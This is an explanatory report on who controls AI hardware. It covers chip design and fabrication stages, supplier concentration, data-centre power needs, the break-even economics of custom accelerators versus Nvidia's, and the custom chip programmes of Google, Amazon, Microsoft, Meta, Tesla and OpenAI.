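# Control of AI hardware: custom chips, chip factories, state investors and data centres in exposed regions

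## How is an AI chip made, and what can an AI company own?

AI models are trained and run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved. Nvidia has about 70% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Its products are merchant chips, which any customer can buy if it has the money and the US government allows the sale. A custom chip is an accelerator designed by or for one AI company, mainly for that company's own use. Google and the chip firm Broadcom have produced seven generations of custom chips since 2014. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have programmes, and OpenAI has started one.

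Some AI companies now want to control more than the design of their chips. They sign contracts for factory capacity years ahead, buy stakes in suppliers or plan chip factories, and they take money, land and electricity from governments for the data centres that house the chips. When one company controls successive stages of production, through ownership or long binding contracts, it is called vertical integration. How far a company can integrate depends on who else works at each stage.

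### From architecture to finished chip

Chipmaking consists of two businesses, design and manufacturing, and most firms are in only one of them. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are "fabless", meaning that they design chips but own no chip factory, or fab. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, makes chips that other companies have designed. Intel and Samsung both design and make chips, and Samsung also runs a foundry for outside customers. An AI company that wants its own accelerator nearly always starts as a fabless designer, because it can design a chip with engineers and software but would need a fab to make one.

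Chip design begins with architecture, when engineers set targets for speed, power and silicon area and divide the chip into blocks. They then describe in code what each block does at each tick of the clock. In most modern designs, only 20–30% of the code is custom, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). The rest consists of licensed blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys. Checking that the design behaves as intended can take up to 70% of the whole effort.

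Designers do all of this in specialised software. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) calculated in *EDA Market Primer* that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold over 85% of the market for it. For some steps there is effectively only one product. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all accept a design only after the designer has checked its layout with Siemens' Calibre program. A designer can negotiate prices with the three vendors but still needs their software.

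Most AI companies also hire a design partner, a firm that turns a customer's design into one a factory can make. The partner contributes circuits, such as Broadcom's high-speed data links, holds the software licences and helps the design meet the foundry's rules. Tom's Hardware credited Broadcom and Marvell with roughly 95% of this business in May 2026. Customers seem to be gaining more choice, though. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecast a 60% share for Broadcom and 8% for Marvell in 2027, with MediaTek and Alchip, both Taiwanese, gaining work from Google and Amazon. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, but a customer with a large order now has perhaps four firms to choose from.

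Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto silicon. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks at about $40 million. Correcting a mistake found after tape-out costs $50–100 million at the most advanced processes and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so such corrections are normal.

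Fabrication then takes three to four months and thousands of steps. The foundry prints many copies of the chip onto a wafer, a disc of silicon, and the share that work is called the yield. Foundries name their processes by generation (5nm, 3nm, 2nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. For custom AI chips, Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at close to 99% among the ten largest users. Samsung is the main alternative. Intel has its most advanced process in production, mainly for its own processors, and Rapidus, a foundry backed by the Japanese government, has begun trial runs. So there are one or two real alternatives, and moving a design to either means redoing much of the layout. Every foundry at this level buys its lithography machines, which do the printing, from a single Dutch company,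 ASML.

An accelerator would spend much of its time waiting for data if its memory were far away. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. According to the think tank MacroPolo, three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is dominant. Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor offer related services, but every major custom AI chip depends on CoWoS or its successor.

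Memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the silicon itself did. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. An AI company short of wafers can try to outbid a phone maker, but there were hardly any other packaging customers to outbid, so more supply had to come from new capacity. TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS capacity from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 120,000 in 2026.

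The last stage is testing. Engineers run the returned chips on special boards, stress them with heat, and sort them into grades. Foundries and packaging firms do much of the routine testing, and this stage has more suppliers than any earlier one.

### Racks, data centres and megawatts

Accelerators are installed in racks, cabinets in which dozens of them operate almost as one machine. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GB300 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors, all liquid-cooled. Lenovo is one of several manufacturers that build such racks, so buyers have a fair choice of supplier. The racks stand in data centres owned by hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run cloud data centres at the largest scale), by specialised companies that rent out computing power, or by the AI developers themselves.

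The industry measures the size of AI data centres in megawatts or gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) because electricity usually limits them. A rack of previous-generation AI chips, no bigger than a wardrobe, already uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Seattle uses roughly one gigawatt on average. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the main factor in where companies build, well ahead of distance from users. Power is also a more durable measure than the chips installed, because an owner may replace the chips with better ones every few years but keep the grid connection and cooling plant.

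A GB300 chip is rated at 1,400 watts, but the processors, network and cooling around it also need power. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. The combined factor is 2.44, or about 3.4 kilowatts per GB300. Epoch AI took the server and network factors from the older GB200 and assumed a site running at full load, so its estimate is probably high. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts per chip with everything included.

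Announced projects fall between the two. Nscale (2025), a British data centre company, planned about 104,000 GB300s for a Texas campus of about 240 megawatts. EnterpriseAM reported that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, planned 18,000 Nvidia chips for a first site of 50 megawatts. The lowest figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce, which put a rack's power consumption at about 140 kilowatts, excluding the building's own needs, according to The Times of Israel.

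| Basis | Kilowatts per chip | Megawatts for 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, rack only | 1.9 | 68 |
| SemiAnalysis, all included | 2.1 | 74 |
| Nscale, Texas campus | 2.3 | 81 |
| Humain, first site | 2.8 | 97 |
| Epoch AI overheads, peak load | 3.4 | 120 |

Some of the spread is because developers may quote power for either the computing equipment alone or the whole site. As a rule of thumb, 35,000 GB300s need about 100 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus can support about 350,000.

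### Degrees of control

An AI company can seek more or less control at any of these stages. The easiest option is to buy chips on the open market or rent them. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a GB300 at $5.00 an hour for a retail customer and about $2.31 for a hyperscaler that owns many of the chips. The retail customer pays more than twice as much, but takes on no design risk and can stop renting at any time. In a shortage, the seller still sets the price and decides whose order to fill first.

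A long-term contract fixes quantities and delivery dates. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030, according to NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement for computing with Nscale in August 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Companies can also contract for earlier stages, as Tesla did in its $16.5 billion deal with Samsung to manufacture its AI6 chip. These contracts reserve supply, but the buyer typically has to pay even if demand for its own products disappoints. If the supplier's factory falls behind, the buyer may receive compensation but will still be short of chips.

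When a customer prepays, the supplier gets money before delivery and can spend it on the machines the order requires. This can lead the supplier to build capacity it would not have risked building alone, and the customer often gets first claim on the output. The supplier still owns the plant, but the customer has in effect lent it money and bears some of the loss if the supplier fails.

A minority stake buys a share of the profits and, depending on the terms, information or a board seat. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025, according to ABI Research, but Synopsys still sells design software to companies whose chips compete with Nvidia's. A stake without a supply agreement gives its holder no right to be served first.

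A company that designs its own chip can choose what the chip does well, and doesn't have to wait for a merchant supplier to build what it needs. How much more it controls depends on the design partner's role. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with Broadcom, OpenAI designs the accelerators, while Broadcom helps develop them and deploys the finished racks. A company can take over more of the partner's work by holding its own software licences and finishing the layout itself, which is called customer-owned tooling. It can also divide the work between partners, as Google has done by giving the training version of its next chip to Broadcom and the version for running models to MediaTek. In all these arrangements, the company still depends on others to make the wafers, and it needs packaging at TSMC, where by May 2026 Nvidia had secured roughly 60% of the capacity, Broadcom 15% and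 AMD 11%. Access to Broadcom's allocation is presumably part of what its customers pay for.

A company that wants to manufacture chips can license a process, the tested recipe for making chips of a given generation. *AI Hardware EDA & Chip Design 2026 Complete Guide* (Kim, 2026) describes how Rapidus is doing this with technology from IBM. The licence saves years of research, but it doesn't supply the machines or the experience that produces a good yield. The licensee may also have to negotiate again for the next generation.

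A company that fully owns a stage of chip production decides what gets made and which customers are served. Amazon has this control over design because it bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Owning a fab is a much heavier commitment, because the owner has to maintain utilisation, the share of the factory's capacity in use. A foundry can fill a gap with another customer's order, but an AI company whose fab makes only its own chips cannot. Elon Musk's Terafab project aims at this kind of ownership. Even a company with its own fab would still depend on outside suppliers. Intel has designed and made its own chips for decades, yet it accounted for $772 million of Synopsys' revenue in the 2024 financial year.

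Governments hold power over the supply chain from outside it, as investors or hosts and as licensors. A state investor is a sovereign wealth fund, state-controlled company or government that takes a stake in a business, and some states also host the site. In Abu Dhabi, the state-backed company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reports that G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. A host has physical access to the hardware and to any model weights stored there. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In the United States, the licensor is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It grades chips partly by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the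 bit length of the numbers involved. Its rules are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country without authorisation. BIS has also had to consider remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who never possesses them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is enough for about 100 megawatts, a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

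## Why do AI developers design their own chips?

An AI developer may design its own accelerator to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, to get more chips during a shortage, to have a chip that suits its own models, or to strengthen its position when it negotiates with Nvidia. A programme can achieve some of these aims and not others. For instance, a design that saves no money directly might still help the developer get a discount from Nvidia.

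### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of producing the goods. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so about $25 of every $100 that customers paid went on producing chips and systems. The margin overstates what a customer could save by designing its own chip, because the customer would also have to pay engineers, as Nvidia does. But Nvidia's operating expenses were only $9.2 billion that quarter, which left it with $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

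The best public figures on accelerator prices are bank estimates. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports that Morgan Stanley put the 72 accelerators in a B300 rack at about $2.5 million, or roughly $35,000 each, and the newer Rubin accelerator at $55,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives the bank's estimates for whole racks as about $4 million for the GB300 and $7.8 million for its successor, Vera Rubin. The $35,000 estimate may be low, because Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites higher press figures of $6–6.5 million for a GB300 rack.

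These prices add up quickly at the scale AI developers now plan for. In its August earnings call, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA estimated that it could earn about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion for the previous generation and $18 billion for the one before that. At that rate, a developer that filled ten gigawatts with Vera Rubin would pay NVIDIA about $400 billion.

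Economists also expect gains from integration because it can remove double marginalisation. Slade (2020) describes the textbook case, in which one monopolist sells an input to another, who adds a mark-up to a price that already contains one. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of an AI service at a price of p dollars, and the computing for each unit costs $20. A single company controlling both stages would charge $60, sell 40 units and make a profit of $1,600. If the companies are separate, the chip seller does best by charging the developer $60 per unit, and the developer does best by charging customers $80. They sell only 20 units and make a combined profit of $1,200, $400 less than the single company.

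The AI market fits this model only loosely. Developers compete with each other, which limits the second mark-up. Supply also limits sales at the moment. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the August call that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the next fiscal year but that supply would allow only about 70%. If memory and packaging determine how many accelerators the industry can make, removing a mark-up does not increase that number. It does change who keeps the money, which is enough reason for a developer spending tens of billions of dollars to design its own chips.

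### Securing supply

Nvidia expects the shortage to last at least through its fiscal year 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. A developer with its own design has a second source of chips, but both sources depend on TSMC's packaging lines and the same three memory makers. Nvidia has also reserved supply far in advance. Its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* shows supply commitments rising from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mostly for memory. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that they had reached $390 billion by November. A custom chip therefore gets its owner more computing only if the developer or its design partner has reserved wafers, packaging and memory early enough.

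Companies that design their own chips still buy large quantities from Nvidia. Amazon has designed accelerators for years, yet its cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia accelerators between the second half of 2026 and mid-2028. OpenAI plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2029, in addition to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. Both seem to want an additional source of chips, and neither is close to doing without Nvidia.

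Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) that companies that want to lead in AI shouldn't rely on a third party's accelerator for such an important part of their business. Tan has an interest in this argument because developers that follow his advice will usually end up relying on Broadcom.

### Fitting the chip to the models

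Nvidia sells the same accelerator to customers with different models, both for training those models and for running them. A developer that designs its own chip can tailor it to a narrower job. For example, OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

A chip's advertised speed counts only arithmetic, which leaves room to improve inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch weights and stored context from memory. Its arithmetic units may sit idle while the data arrives. Engineers who know the size of the models and how many users each chip will serve at once can balance memory, networking and arithmetic accordingly. OpenAI (2026) described designing Jalapeño this way, and in early tests the chip delivered substantially more performance per watt than the best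 existing accelerators. That comparison dates from June, two months before Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin.

Fitting a chip to the developer's own models is probably the motive that a contract with Nvidia would serve worst. Nvidia has thousands of customers, so it has little reason to give up flexibility for one developer when the others want it. A specialised chip helps most when a developer runs a few similar models at huge scale, and a company with varied or unpredictable work may gain nothing from one.

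### Bargaining power

Having a usable chip of its own limits what a developer will pay for Nvidia's. Suppose that a developer has already paid for a design, and that each chip costs $12,000 to make and does 60% of the work of a $35,000 Nvidia accelerator. The developer can get one Nvidia chip's worth of work for $20,000. For any job that either chip could do, Nvidia has to lower its price towards $20,000 or lose the order. The developer may not need to make many of its own chips to get the lower price, as long as Nvidia believes that it could.

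There is little public sign of this happening in 2026. Kress announced price increases that take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. She expected gross margin to fall to 71–72%, which she attributed to the cost of memory, and then settle at 72–73%. If one customer refuses a chip during a shortage, Nvidia can sell it to another. Many of those other customers have no chip programme to threaten Nvidia with. Buyers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

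Nvidia might offer customers concessions other than lower prices. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, has promised one of them credit support for almost 2 gigawatts of computing, and has given some large customers longer to pay. Nvidia may have offered these terms partly to keep customers who could leave, but it also has other good reasons to finance buyers who can't borrow enough. Threatening to leave should give customers more bargaining power once supply catches up with demand.

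### When a contract can replace ownership

A good enough contract could serve all of these motives by fixing a low price, reserving supply and even obliging the seller to adapt the chip. Economists have studied for decades why companies sometimes prefer ownership to contracts.

Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that using markets is costly, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids some of that cost, but the buyer can't say years ahead exactly what it will want. The contract therefore sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase argued that such an arrangement begins to resemble a firm. A firm keeps growing until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market. Coase thought open-ended contracts mattered less for commodities,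 because buyers can state the main terms in advance. That is roughly true of a standard Nvidia rack but much less true of a custom chip, because the developer's models will change while engineers are still designing the chip.

Later work by Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) and by Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, studied investments that are worth less outside a business relationship than within it. Suppose a developer could save $160 million by spending $100 million to adapt its software to one supplier's chips. Once the developer has spent the money, the supplier can raise its price and take half the saving, leaving the developer with $80 million for its $100 million. If the developer expects this, it won't adapt the software, even though doing so would have created $60 million of value. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

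Code written for Nvidia's chips is an investment of this kind, but a custom chip creates new ones. If the design includes Broadcom's data links, replacing Broadcom means redoing part of the chip. Broadcom also takes a risk, since its engineers work on a product that only one customer will buy, so it will want firm commitments from that customer.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that these arguments don't explain why a self-interested supplier who exploits a customer would behave better as that customer's employee. They argued that ownership gives a company residual rights, meaning the right to decide everything the contract leaves out. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer and then wants more, whoever owns the press decides whether to print them. In their model, the two sides agree on an extra print run whenever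 it is worthwhile, but the owner of the press gets a larger share of the gain. Each side can foresee its share, so ownership affects how much effort and money each puts in at the start.

Buying a supplier therefore gives the buyer more reason to invest but gives the supplier's managers less, because someone else can now overrule them. Integration is worthwhile only if the first effect is larger. This is a reasonable explanation of why AI developers have so far owned the chip's architecture, which depends on what they know about their own models, and left manufacturing to TSMC, whose engineers' effort determines the yield.

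Contracts work well when both sides can describe what they want and check that they got it. A contract can also let companies share profits. Hart (1990) noted that profit sharing between independent companies removes conflicts over price just as a merger would, but that an independent company can hide money or misreport its profits. An owner may be better able to prevent that. In a related arrangement, Nvidia guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a data centre and takes a share of the revenue above that minimum. Nvidia may have chosen to share revenue because it is easier to check than profit.

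### The break-even calculation

Whether a custom chip saves money depends mostly on how many its owner will use. Let F be the fixed cost of the design, P the price of a merchant chip, c the cost of making one custom chip, and r the custom chip's performance relative to the merchant chip. A number N of custom chips costs F + cN and does the work of rN merchant chips, which would have cost PrN. Setting the two equal gives

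N = F ÷ (P × r − c)

If a custom chip costs $1 billion to design and $12,000 per unit, and has 0.6 times the performance of a $35,000 merchant chip, each unit saves the developer $9,000. The developer then breaks even at about 111,000 chips. At a relative performance of 0.4, the saving falls to $2,000 and the break-even point rises to 500,000 chips. Below about 0.34, the developer never recovers the design cost, however many chips it makes.

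Of these inputs, only the $35,000 comes from a published estimate, Morgan Stanley's for the B300. The other three are illustrative, and $12,000 now looks too low for a chip with as much memory as Nvidia's newest. In *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Zafar reported the investment bank Bernstein's view that the latest high-bandwidth memory could cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,300. If the rest of a comparable custom chip costs around $5,000, the total is roughly $20,000. Because Nvidia's price has also risen, to $55,000 for Rubin, the custom chip would still break even at about 77,000 chips, assuming a relative performance of 0.6.

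Electricity changes the break-even point less than one might expect. By the earlier rule of thumb, a GB300 accounts for about 2.9 kilowatts. At the US industrial average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, which Wing takes from official statistics, running one continuously costs about $2,300 a year, or $9,200 over an assumed four years. If the custom chip does the same work per watt as Nvidia's, the electricity costs cancel out and the break-even point stays at 111,000. If it uses as much power as Nvidia's but does only 60% of the work, the break-even point rises to about 188,000. If it does 30% more work per watt, the break-even point falls to about 97,000. Efficiency is worth more than this to a developer that can't get a larger grid connection, because it determines how much computing fits on the site.

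The equipment around the chip can matter far more. By Morgan Stanley's figures, everything in a GB300 rack other than the accelerators costs about $20,000 per accelerator. If each custom chip needs the same amount of surrounding equipment but does only 60% of the work, the saving per chip falls to $1,000 and the break-even point rises to a million chips. Designers can avoid much of this extra cost by using simpler racks or putting more chips in each one, but a slow chip is still a poor bargain even at a very low price.

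| Case | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, relative performance 0.6 | $9,000 | 111,000 |
| Relative performance 0.4 | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| Rubin's price, dearer memory, 0.6 | $13,000 | 77,000 |
| Base case, same power use per chip as Nvidia's | $5,300 | 188,000 |
| Base case, same rack equipment per chip as Nvidia's | $1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A delay lowers a custom chip's performance relative to Nvidia's chips. Suppose the chip arrives a year late, by which time Nvidia offers 50% more performance for the same price. Relative performance drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and a developer that had planned to use 200,000 of the chips ends up $600 million worse off instead of $800 million better off. The developer also needs other chips to run its models during that year. If it had to rent 120,000 GB300s at the retail rate of $5.00 an hour, it would pay about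 $2.8 billion more than a hyperscaler spends on running its own. A large customer would negotiate a better rate, but renting could still cost more than designing the chip.

The fixed cost of designing a chip hardly matters to the largest developers. If OpenAI's chips used as much power as GB300s, 10 gigawatts would power about 3.5 million of them, and a $1 billion design would add less than $300 to the cost of each. For a developer that needs only 50,000 chips, the same design would add $20,000 per chip, so it should almost certainly buy from Nvidia.

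### Software, speed and the risk of guessing wrong

People who doubt that customers can leave Nvidia usually point to software. Developers program Nvidia's accelerators through CUDA, the company's own software platform. Much of a model's code can move between chips fairly easily, but the kernels can't. A kernel is a short program for one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and its speed depends on how it divides the data among a particular chip's memory and processors. On a different chip it may run badly or not at all. A company that switches also has to replace its debugging tools and retrain its staff. Programmers write for the chips that most people have, which reinforces Nvidia's position. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that nearly all open models run on its hardware.

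This lock-in is weakest for the companies most likely to design chips. A leading developer already employs people to write kernels, and it needs kernels only for its own few models. When OpenAI announced Jalapeño, it already had one of its models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, running on samples of the chip. AI coding tools should further reduce the work of switching, because kernels are easy to test. Engineers can check that a new kernel produces the same numbers as the old one and measure how fast it runs. But the same tools can also improve kernels for Nvidia's chips. Huang also argued that AI services will spread to data centres around the world that their developers didn't build, where Nvidia's chips are already the standard. A developer that wants to rent capacity in many countries will have to keep its models running on Nvidia's chips too.

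Nvidia also improves its chips quickly. While Google, Amazon and AMD were catching up with its earlier racks, it designed six chips together for the Vera Rubin generation so that the whole rack works as one accelerator (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia says this gives 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation. Gains that large probably apply only to favourable workloads, but a small fraction of them would cause the drop in relative performance in the example above. A slower custom chip can still be worth building if it does its owner's work more cheaply, and Nvidia's price per chip rose by 57% between the two generations.

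Few companies have the engineers to design their own chips. Huang said that most companies lack either the skills or the desire to put together their own AI systems, and they would be competing with Nvidia, whose operating expenses are running at an annual rate of about $37 billion. Developers mainly address the shortage of engineers by working with design partners. OpenAI works with Broadcom on the chip and with Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, on the boards and racks. This lets a developer hire fewer specialists, but it has to pay the partners' margins and depend on the partners for the next version.

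The hardest objection to answer is that a developer has to settle the chip's design long before it knows what models the chip will run. A design begun in 2026 might still be in use in 2031. If researchers find a better kind of model by then, or users' needs change, a chip built around today's models may have the wrong balance of memory and arithmetic. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $60 billion and argued that an investment of that size needs hardware that can switch between training and inference and run any type of model. Other customers can also use flexible hardware. A lender can repossess Nvidia chips and rent them to someone else, whereas a custom chip may be useless to anyone but its designer, so a developer may have to pay more to borrow against it.

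Developers know more about their future models than Nvidia does, and they can limit the risk that a custom chip won't suit later models by using custom chips for steady, predictable inference and merchant chips for research. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run large language models in general, which guards against changes in its own models but not against a shift away from language models.

A shorter design cycle would help more, and AI has started to shorten it. OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for an advanced chip of this type. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design, but the company also credited Broadcom's expertise and the close work between its own software and hardware teams, and it did not say how much each contributed. The whole project, up to first deployment, was expected to take more than two and a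 half years. McKay reported in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* that the two companies had already worked together for 18 months by October 2025, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026.

Nvidia's engineers also use AI tools, and Kress told investors that these had already made them more productive. So AI has lowered the cost of designing a chip without necessarily closing the gap with Nvidia. For a large developer, the time saved is probably worth more than the money. Halving a $1 billion design cost would save OpenAI about $140 on each of 3.5 million chips, while a year's delay in the earlier example reduced the saving by $7,000 per chip.

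## What have custom chips delivered so far?

Google and Amazon run enough custom chips to show up in estimates of the world's AI computing power. The other programmes are much smaller, and OpenAI's chip was barely past laboratory testing by late 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Most companies don't publish how many chips they make, so the estimates are based partly on earnings reports, often with significant uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, by comparing top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. This comparison overrates chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory. By this measure, Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly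 because of its own chips. The count excludes Meta's and Microsoft's chips because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a projection that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, with custom chip shipments growing by 44.6% and merchant chip shipments by 16.1%. This implies that the custom share was about 24% in 2025. A gain of about four percentage points in a year is substantial, but at that pace custom chips would take more than five years to reach half of shipments.

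### Google and Amazon

Google installed its first tensor processing units (TPUs) in 2015, to run models rather than train them. In 2017 its engineers reported that the TPU did this work 15 to 30 times faster than the Intel processor and Nvidia accelerator they compared it with. Neither of those chips was designed for neural networks, and Nvidia has since built units for the same arithmetic into its own chips, so a gap that large is unlikely today. Later TPUs also train models, including Google's Gemini family. Broadcom began production shipments of the eighth generation in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that this generation at least matched Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but Broadcom sells the TPU and so has an interest in the comparison.

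Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018, but until recently it kept the chips in its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and notes that this will have to change, because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. For those customers the TPU is in effect a merchant chip. Google can spread its design costs over more units, and buyers get an alternative to Nvidia without designing their own chips. But Google also sells AI models, so when chips are scarce it may have to choose between filling a competitor's order and its own. Nvidia has much less reason to favour one developer's models over another's.

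Amazon introduced Inferentia, a chip for running models, in 2019 and Trainium, a chip for training them, in 2022. Trainium is now used for both. When Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024, it advertised 30–40% better performance for the price than the Nvidia-based servers it was then renting out. Amazon sets the rental price of both, so the figure indicates what customers can save but is weak evidence of what Amazon saves. Trainium3 followed in December 2025. The largest known installation is Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips when it opened in October 2025.

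Having Anthropic as a customer probably matters as much to Amazon as the design of its chip. Amazon can't make its cloud customers rewrite their software for an unfamiliar accelerator, and most already have code that runs on Nvidia's. Anthropic has its own kernel programmers to do that work, and it is large enough to keep many of the chips busy. Google had less need of such a customer because its search, advertising and Gemini teams could fill TPUs with work from the start.

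### Microsoft, Meta and Tesla

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. Its successor, Maia 200, arrived in January 2026, after the press had reported a delay of at least six months. Microsoft said the new chip gave 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was then using, and would run OpenAI's models among others. A delay of a few months can erase much of that advantage, because Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year.

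Meta has the best published evidence of savings. It uses its MTIA chip (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) largely to rank posts and choose advertisements. In 2025 its engineers reported that the second generation had cut the total cost of ownership by 44% compared with accelerators sold on the open market. The figure comes from models in daily use, and Meta wasn't trying to sell the chip. The result shows that a custom chip can be much cheaper for a large, steady job that its owner understands well. Meta might not save as much on its language models, because recommendation models, unlike language models, look up many small pieces of data and do comparatively little arithmetic on each.

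Tesla's chips mostly go into cars. In 2019 it replaced Nvidia's processors in its vehicles with its own, which Samsung manufactured. Its next two designs, AI5 and AI6, are meant for cars, robots and data centres. Samsung and TSMC are both due to make AI5, and Tesla's contract with Samsung covers AI6. Musk said in November 2025 that Tesla would not have enough AI5 chips to switch over its production lines until mid-2027. Tesla has had less success with training. It disbanded the team behind its Dojo training computer in August 2025, and Musk announced in January 2026 that work on a new version would resume. Tesla has therefore shown that it can replace Nvidia's chips in cars, a much smaller task than replacing them in data centres.

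### OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators. Broadcom planned to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. OpenAI had signed only a term sheet for the racks, an outline that normally precedes a binding contract. Some speculated at the time that OpenAI was the unnamed customer behind a $10 billion order at Broadcom. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said jokingly that he hadn't received such an order from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips*.

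Work on the chip began well before the announcement, in mid-2024 according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), which counts about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out. OpenAI's figure of nine months starts later, at the initial design, but both times are fast for a first chip.

TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026* relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC would make the first version of OpenAI's chip on its 3nm process and the second on A16, a more advanced one. The newspaper doubted that OpenAI could get enough of TSMC's capacity to bring its costs down, because Google, Nvidia and AMD had already reserved so much. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* has since confirmed that TSMC makes the first version at 3nm.

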